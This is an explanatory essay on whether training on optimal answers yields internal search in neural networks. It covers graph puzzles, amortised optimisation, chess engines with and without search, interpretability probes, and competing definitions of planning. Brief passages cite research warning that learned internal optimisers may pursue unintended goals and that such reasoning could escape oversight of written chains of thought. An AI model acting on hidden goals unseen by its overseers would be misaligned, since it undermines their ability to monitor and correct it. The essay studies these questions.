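# Can training on optimal answers produce reasoning? Learned mappings and deliberation over candidate solutions

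## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning is the practice of getting a computer program to do a task by adjusting it on examples instead of writing out the rules by hand. In one common form, developers show the program many problems, each with its best answer, and adjust the program until its answers match, without telling it how to find them. A program trained this way may pick the best move in a game by comparing several moves and their likely results, or by going straight from the position to the move without any comparison. Both methods can produce the same move, so we can't tell from the move alone which one the program used.

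### Four ways to arrive at B

A small puzzle makes the difference concrete. A start node S has three arms, each two nodes long. One runs from S through A to D, one through B to E, and one through C to F. The goal is E, and the task is to name the first step on the path from S to the goal. The best first step is B. A computer receives the puzzle as a line of text that lists the edges, then the start, then the goal:

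S–B, B–E, S–A, A–D, S–C, C–F; start S; goal E

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed graphs of this shape in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* as a minimal task that requires looking ahead. At least four quite different procedures output B.

The crudest is a stored table. It holds the exact line of text above with B written beside it, and it contains nothing about arms or paths. If one label changes, the table has no entry for the new line. Tables also grow quickly. If the seven labels may sit anywhere, any arm may hold the goal and the six edges may come in any order, this toy puzzle has 1,814,400 versions. With ten arms of five nodes each, the number is about 10¹²⁵. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence puts a full table for chess at 10¹⁵⁰ entries or more, against fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.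 A table can therefore cover a training set but not the whole of any interesting domain.

A rule based on a surface cue needs far less room. Suppose the puzzles always list the goal's arm first. Then the rule "take the second letter of the first edge" gives B here and the right answer to every other puzzle written the same way. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it fits the training data without solving the intended problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan name one such shortcut after Clever Hans, a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Hans had learned to stop tapping when his coach gave an involuntary sign, and his answers were wrong when the coach was away. Shuffling the edges similarly removes the cue from the puzzle. If S–C comes first, the rule returns C instead of B.

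A third procedure traces back from the goal. It finds the edge between E and B, finds that B joins S, and outputs B. It works regardless of labels or edge order, and it never uses A or C. In arms this short, the trace is a single lookup because the node next to the goal is the answer. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) leaves two-node arms out of its tests for that reason. Longer arms need a chain of lookups, each depending on the one before.

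The fourth procedure starts at S and follows all three arms. A leads to D, B leads to E, and C leads to F. The procedure compares these three ends with the goal and picks B. Only this procedure weighs alternatives. A, B and C are its candidates, the possible answers it represents before choosing one.

Weighing alternatives takes extra steps or memory. For a graph with *k* arms of *m* nodes, Xu and colleagues count *m* steps for tracing back, with only one arm held in memory. Following every arm at once also takes *m* steps but requires holding all *k* arms in memory. Following them one after another takes up to *k* × *m* steps, which is six in the small puzzle. Tracing back is therefore the least demanding procedure that always works on these graphs, and it doesn't consider the alternatives at all.

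### One function, several procedures

Computer scientists have long distinguished a function, or mapping, which pairs each input with an output, from a procedure, which is a way of computing those outputs. Russell and Norvig separate the "agent function", an abstract description of what an agent does in every situation, from the "agent program" that runs on a machine and produces that behaviour. They illustrate this with square roots. Engineers and schoolchildren once looked up the square root of 2 in a printed table, and a pocket calculator now computes the same number with a five-line program.

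The distinction limits what anyone can learn from answers. The table and the surface cue agree with the other two procedures on the original puzzle but differ from them once the labels or the order of the edges change. Xu and colleagues guard against both by assigning labels at random, shuffling the edges, and keeping every test problem out of the training set. A system that still answers correctly is very unlikely to be using a table or the listing order. However, tracing back gives the same answer as comparing all the arms on every graph of this kind, whatever its size, so no number of correct answers can show which of the two a system uses. These graphs are therefore a good test of whether a system can carry out several dependent steps, but a weak test of whether it compares candidates.

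This raises the questions of whether training that scores only the answer can produce the fourth procedure, and how an observer could tell that it had. The fourth procedure is called deliberation, which is roughly a search in which comparing candidates causes the answer.

The distinction matters in practice because a system that consults its knowledge of consequences can adapt when circumstances change. Russell and Norvig compare two automated taxis. One follows a fixed rule to brake when it sees brake lights ahead. The other works out that the car in front will slow down and that only braking will avoid a collision. If it starts to rain, the second taxi only has to update its estimate of how well its brakes work, whereas someone would have to rewrite many of the first taxi's rules.

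The question also matters for oversight. Developers can read the reasoning that a language model writes down, but Xu and colleagues point out that the value of doing so depends on how much the model can work out without writing. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a study of a box-pushing puzzle game, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also warn that a system that has learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning may have picked up goals other than those its developers trained for.

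### What training changes

The systems at issue are neural networks, which are long calculations done in layers. The puzzle goes in as a list of numbers, each layer multiplies and combines the numbers it receives and passes the result on, and the last layer gives a score to each possible answer. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The multipliers are its weights, which training changes. One run from input to output is a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass has the same number of sequential steps whether the arms are two nodes long or twenty.

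In supervised learning, each training problem comes with the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is B, and an untrained network gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.4 and C 0.3. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, here −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Once B has a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. The formula doesn't include D, F or any step on the way to B. A network that reads a table and a network that compares three arms receive the same penalty if they put the same probability on B. The penalty can favour one procedure over another only on problems where their answers differ. Apart from the penalty, some procedures may be easier to reach by small changes to the weights. Answer-only training is training in which the target or the reward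 concerns only the answer, never the steps that lead to it.

Reinforcement learning replaces the correct answer with a score. The learner, called an agent, tries an action and receives a number called a reward. In the puzzle, it might try A and receive 0. That result doesn't show that B would have earned 1; the agent has to try B to find out. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The agent's policy maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. After training, the puzzle-solver's policy maps the line of text to B with probability close to 1.

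Many agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, good estimates for the steps to A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0. Picking the highest of these can look like the fourth procedure, but an agent that compares scores for actions has not necessarily compared their predicted results. If the agent has met this exact puzzle often, the estimates may only summarise past attempts. If the puzzle is new, a network has to derive them from the list of edges, which it could do either by following each arm or by using a cue in the order of the list.

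A language model can also work through a problem in writing. It is a network that outputs text piece by piece, using one forward pass for each piece and adding that piece to the input for the next pass. The text it writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. On the puzzle it might write "E joins B and B joins S, so the first step is B", which puts tracing back into words. Or it might write that A ends at D, B at E and C at F, and then choose. An outcome reward is the same for both texts if they lead to the same answer. Writing also lifts the limit of a single pass, because later passes can build on what earlier ones wrote. Xu and colleagues chose supervised training partly because reinforcement learning usually lets a model reason in writing, and they wanted to know what a model could do without that.

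### Agents with and without a world model

A world model is anything that takes a situation and an action and returns the situation that follows. In the puzzle, it would return F for "at C, move outward". An agent can use a world model to answer Russell and Norvig's question "What will happen if I do such-and-such?" before it acts.

A model-based agent has a separate world model and a routine that uses it. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, is a standard example. It runs a tree search over a model of its environment and picks the action with the best predicted consequences. We know that MuZero compares candidate actions because its designers programmed it to.

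Model-free agents have no such part. They learn by trial and error, and their designers supply only a network that turns the current situation into a policy and often a value estimate. The term "model-free" describes this design and leaves open what the network computes after millions of adjustments. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such an agent can nevertheless learn to choose actions by predicting and evaluating their consequences. Bush, Chung and colleagues argue that behaviour cannot settle the question, because some other mechanism might produce the same planning-like behaviour in the environments where researchers test the agent.

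### Looking inside

Researchers therefore turn to the activations. Their basic tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one given piece of information from the activations. For the puzzle, a researcher could run the network on thousands of graphs, record the activations, and train a probe to predict the node at the end of the first arm that the network will not choose. A linear probe, the simplest kind, scores each possible label with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the label with the highest score.

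The probe should be simple because the list of edges already determines where each arm ends. A large classifier might work out the endpoints itself, and we would wrongly credit the network. Bush and colleagues check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input. If the probe does much better on the activations, the network has probably done the work.

Even a very accurate probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe reads, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its answer. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that showing this requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. In the puzzle, a researcher could alter the activations until the probe reads that A leads to E and B leads to D. If the network now answers A, the altered information affected its answer. If it still answers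 B, the network probably didn't use what the probe read, or the edit missed other copies of it.

A switch to A would still not prove that the network compares arms. A network that traces back from the goal also has a link between E and B, so an edit that moves this link to A would change its answer too. A more informative edit changes only the rejected candidate, so that A's arm also seems to reach the goal. A network that compares the arms should then shift some probability from B to A. A network that only traces back from E along B's arm has nothing about the end of A's arm to edit, so B should keep its full probability.

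## Learning to give the best answer directly

Comparing candidates takes computation, which a system can do before or after it receives a problem. A chess program can compare lines of play on each turn, or its developers can run millions of comparisons in advance and train a network on the results so that it outputs a good move straight away. This use of training is called amortisation.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

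Let x be a problem, y a possible answer, and f(x, y) a score for how good that answer is. In chess, x is the position, y a legal move, and f the chance of winning after the move. The best answer is

y⋆(x) = the y that maximises f(x, y)

A direct optimiser searches for this y after receiving x and starts again for every new x. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* gives planning and Monte Carlo tree search as the classic examples. An amortised optimiser is a network ŷ(x; θ), where θ stands for all its weights. Developers choose θ in advance by training on many problems, so that one forward pass gives an answer close to y⋆(x). It is called amortised because the computation used in training is spread over all the problems the network later answers.

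Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes two ways to choose θ. Regression uses problems that somebody has already solved:

choose θ to minimise the average of ‖y⋆(x) − ŷ(x; θ)‖²

Objective-based training uses the score and needs no solutions:

choose θ to maximise the average of f(x, ŷ(x; θ))

Amos writes f as a cost, so the signs are reversed there. Regression is a form of supervised learning, and it can fail when a problem has several good answers. If a car can avoid a tree by steering one metre left or right, the squared penalty averaged over both answers is lowest for driving straight into the tree. Objective-based training handles ties better but can get stuck on an answer that is better only than similar answers. When f gives no gradient, reinforcement learning can be used for the same goal.

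Learning to give the answer directly can save a lot of time. In one of Amos's examples, a network took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. The distinction applies to language models too. A reader of Millidge's post points out that developers can sample many answers and keep the one a scoring model rates highest, or train the model so that its first answer already scores well.

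Amos calls a model fully amortised if it maps an input x to an answer without access to the objective f. Like "model-free", the term describes the model's design. The network's layers might still compute something like f for several candidates and compare the results. Millidge expects that a powerful search of this kind would be hard to build into a fixed-length forward pass, but one reader replies that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs.

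### From a tree search to a training target

AlphaZero learns board games only by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and returns a policy (a probability for each legal move) and a value (a prediction of the game's result). Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations.

Each round of the search starts at the current position. The program uses a formula to pick a move, then a reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. It runs the network once on that position. The value estimates how this line of play turns out, and the policy gives starting probabilities for the possible next moves. The program then goes back along the line, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average result. It repeats this process hundreds of times.

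In its usual form, the formula picks the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the move's average result so far, P(a) is its probability under the policy, n(a) is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with high probability under the policy, and it shrinks as a move is visited more often.

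Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives a rook move a probability of 0.6, a knight move 0.3 and a pawn move 0.1. Every visit to the rook move returns a result of 0.4, every visit to the knight move 0.7 and every visit to the pawn move 0.3. With c set to 1 and untried moves counted as 0, the search chooses the rook move in the first four rounds. By the fifth round, the rook move's bonus has shrunk enough that the knight move scores slightly higher, at 0.671 to 0.668. The knight move's better results then keep it ahead for the next five rounds. After ten rounds, the rook move has four visits, the knight move six and the pawn move none. In a real search, the results would also change as the tree grew, because each round evaluates a position further along.

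These visit counts become the training target. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give the target probability of a move as proportional to n(a)^(1/τ), where τ is the temperature. With τ = 1, the targets here are 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The training penalty is −Σ π(a) ln P(a), where π(a) is the target. The penalty is 0.93 for the network's original probabilities and would fall to its minimum of 0.67 if they matched the targets. Training therefore moves probability from the rook move to the knight move, so the network favours the knight move before any search begins. The value is trained separately on the final results of the games, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source system built on AlphaZero's method.

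The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better games and training targets. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes how this loop takes a network from random moves to superhuman play without human examples.

The only information the target takes from the tree is the number of visits to each first move. It leaves out the replies and later positions that made the knight move look better. This is answer-only training, although the target also shows how often the search visited the alternatives.

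### What the search still adds

If amortisation were complete, removing search after training would not weaken a program's play. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested AlphaZero and Leela with and without search in a tournament between chess programs. The table gives the Elo ratings of these programs, of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and of the researchers' own network. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

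| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Top move of the policy, one pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Best value after each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Tree search, 400 rounds | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Top move of the policy, one pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Best value after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
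| Leela Chess Zero | Tree search, 400 rounds | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | Best predicted score among legal moves | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | Its own search, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Leela's policy alone is 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, so a network can learn far more of what search finds than AlphaZero's did, though Leela's policy is still much weaker than the same network with search. Ruoss and colleagues caution against close comparisons between programs, because their training and inputs differ. Comparing one program with and without search mostly avoids this problem.

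Jones measured how much training it takes to replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models and had them play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much during play to perform equally well. For example, a player that needs 150 units of computation per move could manage with 10 after ten times as much training. This trade-off holds down to a tree with a single position, where the player does no search.

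Jones was surprised that computation during training and computation during play could so easily replace each other, because he had thought the same improvement would take much less computation during play. A search has to solve only the current position, whereas training has to prepare for every position that might come up. The exact rate of exchange may not carry over to chess, because Hex on this board is simple enough for the best models to match a program that plays perfectly.

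### Scoring every move and naming one

Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on Stockfish's evaluations instead of on self-play. They took 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has about 530 million positions and 15 billion scored moves, which would take Stockfish 8,864 days to score without parallel processing. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the score from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million weights.

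A short program chooses each move by running this network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and playing the one with the highest predicted score. Comparing candidates does determine the agent's answer, but the researchers wrote that comparison into the program, and the network only supplies the scores. Ruoss and colleagues say that the agent uses no explicit search, while Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, say that this way of choosing emulates a search one move deep. Both descriptions fit, because the program compares every first move and leaves any assessment of the opponent's replies to the network.

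Ruoss and colleagues also trained a variant that outputs a move in one pass, with Stockfish's best move as its only target. In tests on networks with 9 million weights, this variant solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for the one that scores moves. It matched Stockfish's choice in 56.7% of test positions, against 63.0%. The difference may come partly from the programmed comparison, but the scoring variant also had more training data, because each position provides about 30 scored moves and only one best move. When the researchers gave the variants equal amounts of data, the results largely confirmed that the larger dataset explained the advantage. A target consisting of only the best move also omits how close the other moves came.

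The largest move-scoring agent reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. Against other programs, the agent's rating was 2299. They suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games while programs keep playing, the two groups meet too rarely for their ratings to be comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because nobody has tested such networks at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments.

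The agent also had trouble finishing games that it was winning. When several moves were almost certain to win, it could switch between ways of winning without completing any, since it kept no record of its earlier moves. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a rule that if the top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the agent played Stockfish's top move. Stockfish uses search, so search helped the agent finish some of its wins.

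The version of Stockfish that produced the training scores had a rating of 2711, which was 412 points higher than the largest network's. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million weights raised its rating by 234 points, but roughly doubling that size added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation, in which a network fully reproduces Stockfish's judgement, is still out of reach and that scale alone may not achieve it.

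### Imitating a search in order to play without one

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer that has since outperformed Ruoss and colleagues' network. It represents each of the 64 squares separately and adapts to the ways chess pieces move. They trained it on games that Leela had played against itself with a search of 600 positions per move, using the search's visit counts as targets. Their largest model reached a rating of 2374 by playing the top move from a single pass, and it used about one fifty-sixth as much computation per move as Ruoss and colleagues' largest agent.

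Search still helped. When a program used the same network to evaluate the position after every legal move, its rating rose to 2466 and it solved 97.2% of puzzles, up from 93.5%. Monroe and colleagues also put the network into Leela's full tree search, where it added more than 100 points over an older network and helped Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. Visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move. In the example above, the search had to try the rook move to evaluate it, so 40% of the visits went to that move even though every one returned a worse result. The best move can also depend on who will play the rest of the game. A sacrifice that wins only with an exact follow-up suits a player who can search for it, but may lose for one who can't. The training games also come from players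 that search, and a network playing alone makes different mistakes and reaches positions that those games seldom contain.

Miłosz and colleagues took the Chessformer network released by the Leela project and had it play against itself without search. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of moves that improved its estimated chance of winning. Training also penalized the network for dropping moves that the original had rated highly. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of a set of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its accuracy on forced checkmates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength hardly changed. The best version gained about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8, and the researchers warn that choosing the best of many versions inflates this figure.

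Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the network directly on solutions to puzzles, which seem to require calculation, and kept the test puzzles out of its training. This control solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, the highest share in the study, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. The researchers attribute the decline to a mismatch between puzzle positions and the positions that the network reaches in its own games. A general preference for forcing moves would produce this pattern, since it helps only when a winning combination exists and otherwise does harm.

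Self-play mostly corrected errors where the original network had almost chosen the right move. In 71% of the positions the original network got wrong, the right move was its second choice. Self-play corrected about 41% of the errors where the original network had given the right move a probability above 0.3, and none of the 390 where that probability was below 0.05. The method reinforces only moves that the network tries, so a good move with almost no probability has little chance of being reinforced.

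### More than a table, but not necessarily a search

A network this strong cannot be a table of positions. The first two moves by each side can be played in 197,281 ways, and Ruoss and colleagues point out that almost every new game reaches many positions that were not in the training data, so a table would have no entry for them. They also found that 14.7% of the positions in a sample of ordinary games had appeared in training, mostly from openings, but only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had. Since the largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, memory of those positions can explain very little of its success.

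The network could not have stored its training data item by item. Ruoss and colleagues sorted the scores into 128 bands, so each label takes seven bits and the 15.3 billion labels take about 107 billion bits. The network's 270 million weights, at 32 bits each, hold fewer than 9 billion bits. To fit most of the labels, the network has to use regularities that many positions share.

Using such regularities is generalisation, and it doesn't require search. Beginners learn to count nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. With this rule they can score any position, including one that nobody has reached before, without considering future moves. A large network could combine thousands of more refined rules of the same type. Monroe and colleagues trained a related network to predict human moves and found internal features in it that respond to tactical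 patterns such as forks and pins.

Ruoss and colleagues take their agent's success on new positions as a sign that training can distil an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm into a transformer. Their results show that the network approximates Stockfish's scores, but not how it computes them. Stockfish gets its scores by examining continuations. The network may get similar scores from patterns on the board, from internal look-ahead like that which other researchers report in a Leela network, or from both.

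## What counts as deliberating over candidate solutions

Deliberation has so far meant, roughly, a search in which comparing candidates causes the answer. That is too loose for anyone who wants to look for it inside a network, because a network could do half of it. A harder version of the three-arm puzzle makes the parts easier to separate. Each edge now has a cost, and two of the arms end at the goal:

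S–A 1, A–D 1, S–B 3, B–E 1, S–C 1, C–E 5; start S; goal E

The task is to name the first step on the path from S to E with the lowest total weight. The branch through A doesn't reach E. The path through B has a total weight of 4 and the path through C has a total weight of 6, so the best first step is again B.

### Five conditions

A system deliberates if, after it receives the problem, it represents several candidate solutions, predicts the result of each, evaluates those results by a common standard, selects one candidate by comparing the evaluations, and gives its answer because of that selection. Each condition excludes some systems that meet all the others.

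A system can have an objective and make predictions while considering only one candidate. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, an essay on what people mean by an optimiser, describes a guided missile that uses a simple model of the world to track its target and calculates its course from a formula. (Demski isn't sure that real missiles work this way.) Such a missile never compares one course with another. To count as deliberating in the puzzle, a system has to represent at least one rival to B. It doesn't have to represent both at once. A program could follow B's arm, store the total of 4, and then follow C's arm, as long as it still has the 4 when it reaches the 6.

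A system can also rank candidates without predicting anything. If it follows the rule "take the shortest first edge", it compares 3 for B with 1 for A and 1 for C, without considering where those edges lead. To meet the condition, the system must represent something that would follow from each choice, for example that C leads to E with a total length of 6. The prediction can be rough. Taufeeque and colleagues allow a network to evaluate plans with heuristics or a partial model instead of an exact future state, and Bush and colleagues accept any method of predicting consequences.

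Ranking the candidates requires a standard as well as predictions. One path has a high weight on its first edge and the other on its second, so they can be compared only by their totals. A pass-or-fail standard is enough when just one arm reaches the goal, as in the original puzzle. Classical AI often used such a standard. In the tradition Bush and colleagues describe, planning meant searching for any sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state.

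The comparison must then determine which candidate is chosen. A program might correctly compute both paths' totals and still return whichever path it examined last, in which case the totals would not affect its answer.

A network may choose the winner properly without using that choice in its output. Some layers could carry out the whole comparison while a shortcut elsewhere produces B because B's arm usually comes second in the list. A researcher could check for this by changing the network's stored total for C from 6 to 3. If the output depends on the comparison, it should change to C.

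### How the published definitions differ

Researchers use "planning", "search" and "optimisation" for different subsets of these conditions, so two groups can describe the same network in different words without disagreeing about what it does.

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if a simple model, such as a linear probe, can read those actions from the network's current state with sufficient accuracy, and if changing that state changes the actions to match what the probe then reads. A single plan is enough, just as someone following memorised directions to a station has a plan without needing to consider another route. Search, in their terms, requires the network to come up with several plans, which may be incomplete, predict how each would turn out, and choose the one it rates best.

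Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They compare this definition with others from classical AI, neuroscience and reinforcement learning, all of which mention the outcomes of actions. They don't require the agent to compare two plans. An agent that drafts one route, predicts that a wall will block it and repairs it would qualify, since they count "avoiding or improving bad plans" as evidence of evaluation. Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban and concluded that it plans. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network of the same type that also plays Sokoban and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search, though both conclusions could be true of a single network.

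Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning in language models by what a representation of a future word causes. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must have a representation of "accountant" that causes it to write that word later, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause it to write a context that fits the word, here "an" instead of "a", which they call backward planning. They require these causal effects because being able to predict a future word from the activations is weak evidence of planning. A probe could probably predict the later outputs of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting in twos doesn't require planning. The definition doesn't require the model to consider alternatives, such as "bookkeeper", before settling on "accountant".

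*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a trained network as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. This definition requires comparing candidates by a common standard, but not predicting their consequences. For example, a program that tries whole numbers to find the one whose square is closest to 50 is an optimiser in this sense, though it doesn't predict what will follow from choosing any of them.

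Hubinger and colleagues also argue that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but the person who designed it did the searching. Behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an optimiser, because anyone can describe a bottle cap as perfectly pursuing the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. In worrying about unintended goals, they assume that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. If they are right to be unsure, failing to find a search inside a network would not show that the network has no goals of its own.

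Demski thinks this definition leaves out too much. He distinguishes selection from control. In selection, a process can try any option, get feedback on it and then output one. In control, a system gets only one path through the world, and every step counts. Thermostats and plants are controllers. A chess program is also a controller, because it has to play one real game well, but it contains a selection process that examines many imagined moves. In Demski's view, systems start to look like agents before they contain a search.

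*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a system with two modes. Mode-1 goes directly from perception to action. In Mode-2, an actor module proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts their outcomes, and a cost module scores the predictions. The actor then outputs the first action of the sequence with the lowest estimated cost. The names echo psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Mode-2 meets all five conditions, but it does so because the designer would build in the comparison.

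In the table, "no" means only that a definition doesn't demand the condition. A system that fits the definition may still meet it.

| Definition | Several candidates | Predicted results | Common standard | Selection by comparison | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causally represented plan (Taufeeque and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Search (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied |
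| Planning (Bush and colleagues) | Not explicitly | Yes | Evaluation, but no stated scale | Not explicitly | Yes |
| Latent planning (Hanna and Ameisen) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Optimiser (Hubinger and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| Selection (Demski) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control (Demski) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mode-1 (LeCun) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mode-2 (LeCun) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

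Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search comes closest to deliberation. They call search a decision-making process, which suggests that the selected plan determines what the agent does. The definition of deliberation explicitly requires this, so a comparison that has no effect on the answer doesn't count.

### Hard cases

Tracing back from the goal fails the test in the original puzzle, because the program considers only B's arm. In the version with costs, E has two neighbours, B and C, so a program that starts at E has to follow both arms to S, compare their total costs of 4 and 6, and choose. It now deliberates, even though it works backwards and never looks at A. A system can search in either direction and ignore options that cannot win, and still deliberate.

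The costs also rule out some shortcuts. The rule "choose the arm with the cheapest edge into the goal" gives B, because B–E costs 1 and C–E costs 5. If C–E drops to 2, the path through C costs only 3 and the right answer is C, but the rule still gives B. A puzzle set with varied costs is therefore a better test of comparison than the original graphs, though it still isn't conclusive. A network could find the four relevant edges, calculate 3 + 1 − 1 − 5 in one step, and answer B whenever the result is negative. It would be right about every pair of paths without computing a total for either. The definition excludes this network because it has no separate predicted results, which is a little awkward, since it differs from a network that qualifies only in how it arranges the arithmetic.

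A chess program could use a network to score every legal move in one step, then play the move with the highest score. This system represents the candidates and scores them on a common scale, and the comparison causes the move. Demski would call this selection. His essay includes the extreme case in which options are so easy to evaluate that a process can check them all and output the best.

It is harder to say whether the network also predicts results. The condition has to require a prediction more specific than the chance of winning, such as the loss of a queen two moves later, from which the network derives the score. A score of 0.7 does predict, in one sense, that the player will win about seven times in ten. But if that were enough, the predicted result and its evaluation would be the same thing, and every agent that picks its action from a list of value estimates would deliberate. A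 network deliberates if its scores depend on replies that it represents internally, but not if it computes them only from patterns on the present board.

A system can also keep revising a single plan. Meta AI's account of LeCun's proposal assumes that every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change to a module's input would change the cost. An actor could use this to start from one poor route and adjust it repeatedly until the predicted cost stops falling. If the system evaluates each new version and keeps it only when it is better than the last, the versions are candidates and the process counts as deliberation. If it applies a fixed repair, such as going around any wall in the way, it plans by the standard of Bush and colleagues but does not compare versions. These processes are difficult to distinguish in a real network. Taufeeque and colleagues say that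 most of their evidence fits both a search and a plan that the network refines by heuristics.

Parallel computation raises a different problem, because a network may never write out a whole plan. For example, a network could solve a maze on a grid by storing one number for each open cell. The goal cell starts at 0. In every round, each other cell takes the smallest number next to it and adds 1, so the numbers spread outwards from the goal. After four rounds, the cell to the agent's left holds 2 and the cell to its right holds 4, so the agent steps left. Each number depends on the cells beyond it, so it reflects what would follow from that step. The agent is therefore comparing the predicted results of two candidate steps and choosing the one with the lower number. This is deliberation over first steps, though someone who requires explicit competing plans could reasonably disagree.

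A small change to the maze program would change whether it counts as deliberating. Suppose the agent moves to whichever neighbouring cell receives a number first. The left cell gets its 2 after two rounds, when the right cell still has no number, so the agent moves left without ever evaluating the alternative, which is tracing back from the goal on a grid. An experimenter could tell the two programs apart by waiting until both cells have numbers and then changing the right-hand number from 4 to 1. The original agent should turn around, while the modified one should continue left.

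The last case is a stored table of past deliberations. Someone runs the full comparison on every possible puzzle and keeps only the winning first steps, and a machine then looks up the answers. The machine compares nothing when the puzzle arrives, and it holds no total for C that anyone could change. In a sense, an earlier comparison still caused each answer, just as a driver may take a route today because she compared it with others years ago. The definition therefore requires the comparison to take place after the system receives the problem. Without that clause, a perfectly amortised network would count as deliberating because of work that its teacher did.

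### Block's argument from a stored table

The philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that behaviour can't define intelligence. By intelligence he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else. He argues against a refined version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

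1. Suppose that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.
2. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Programmers could therefore, in principle, list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine could search this list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and type its next line. It would reply sensibly to whatever anyone said for an hour.
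4. By the supposition, this machine is intelligent.
5. The machine is plainly not intelligent.
6. The supposition is therefore false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

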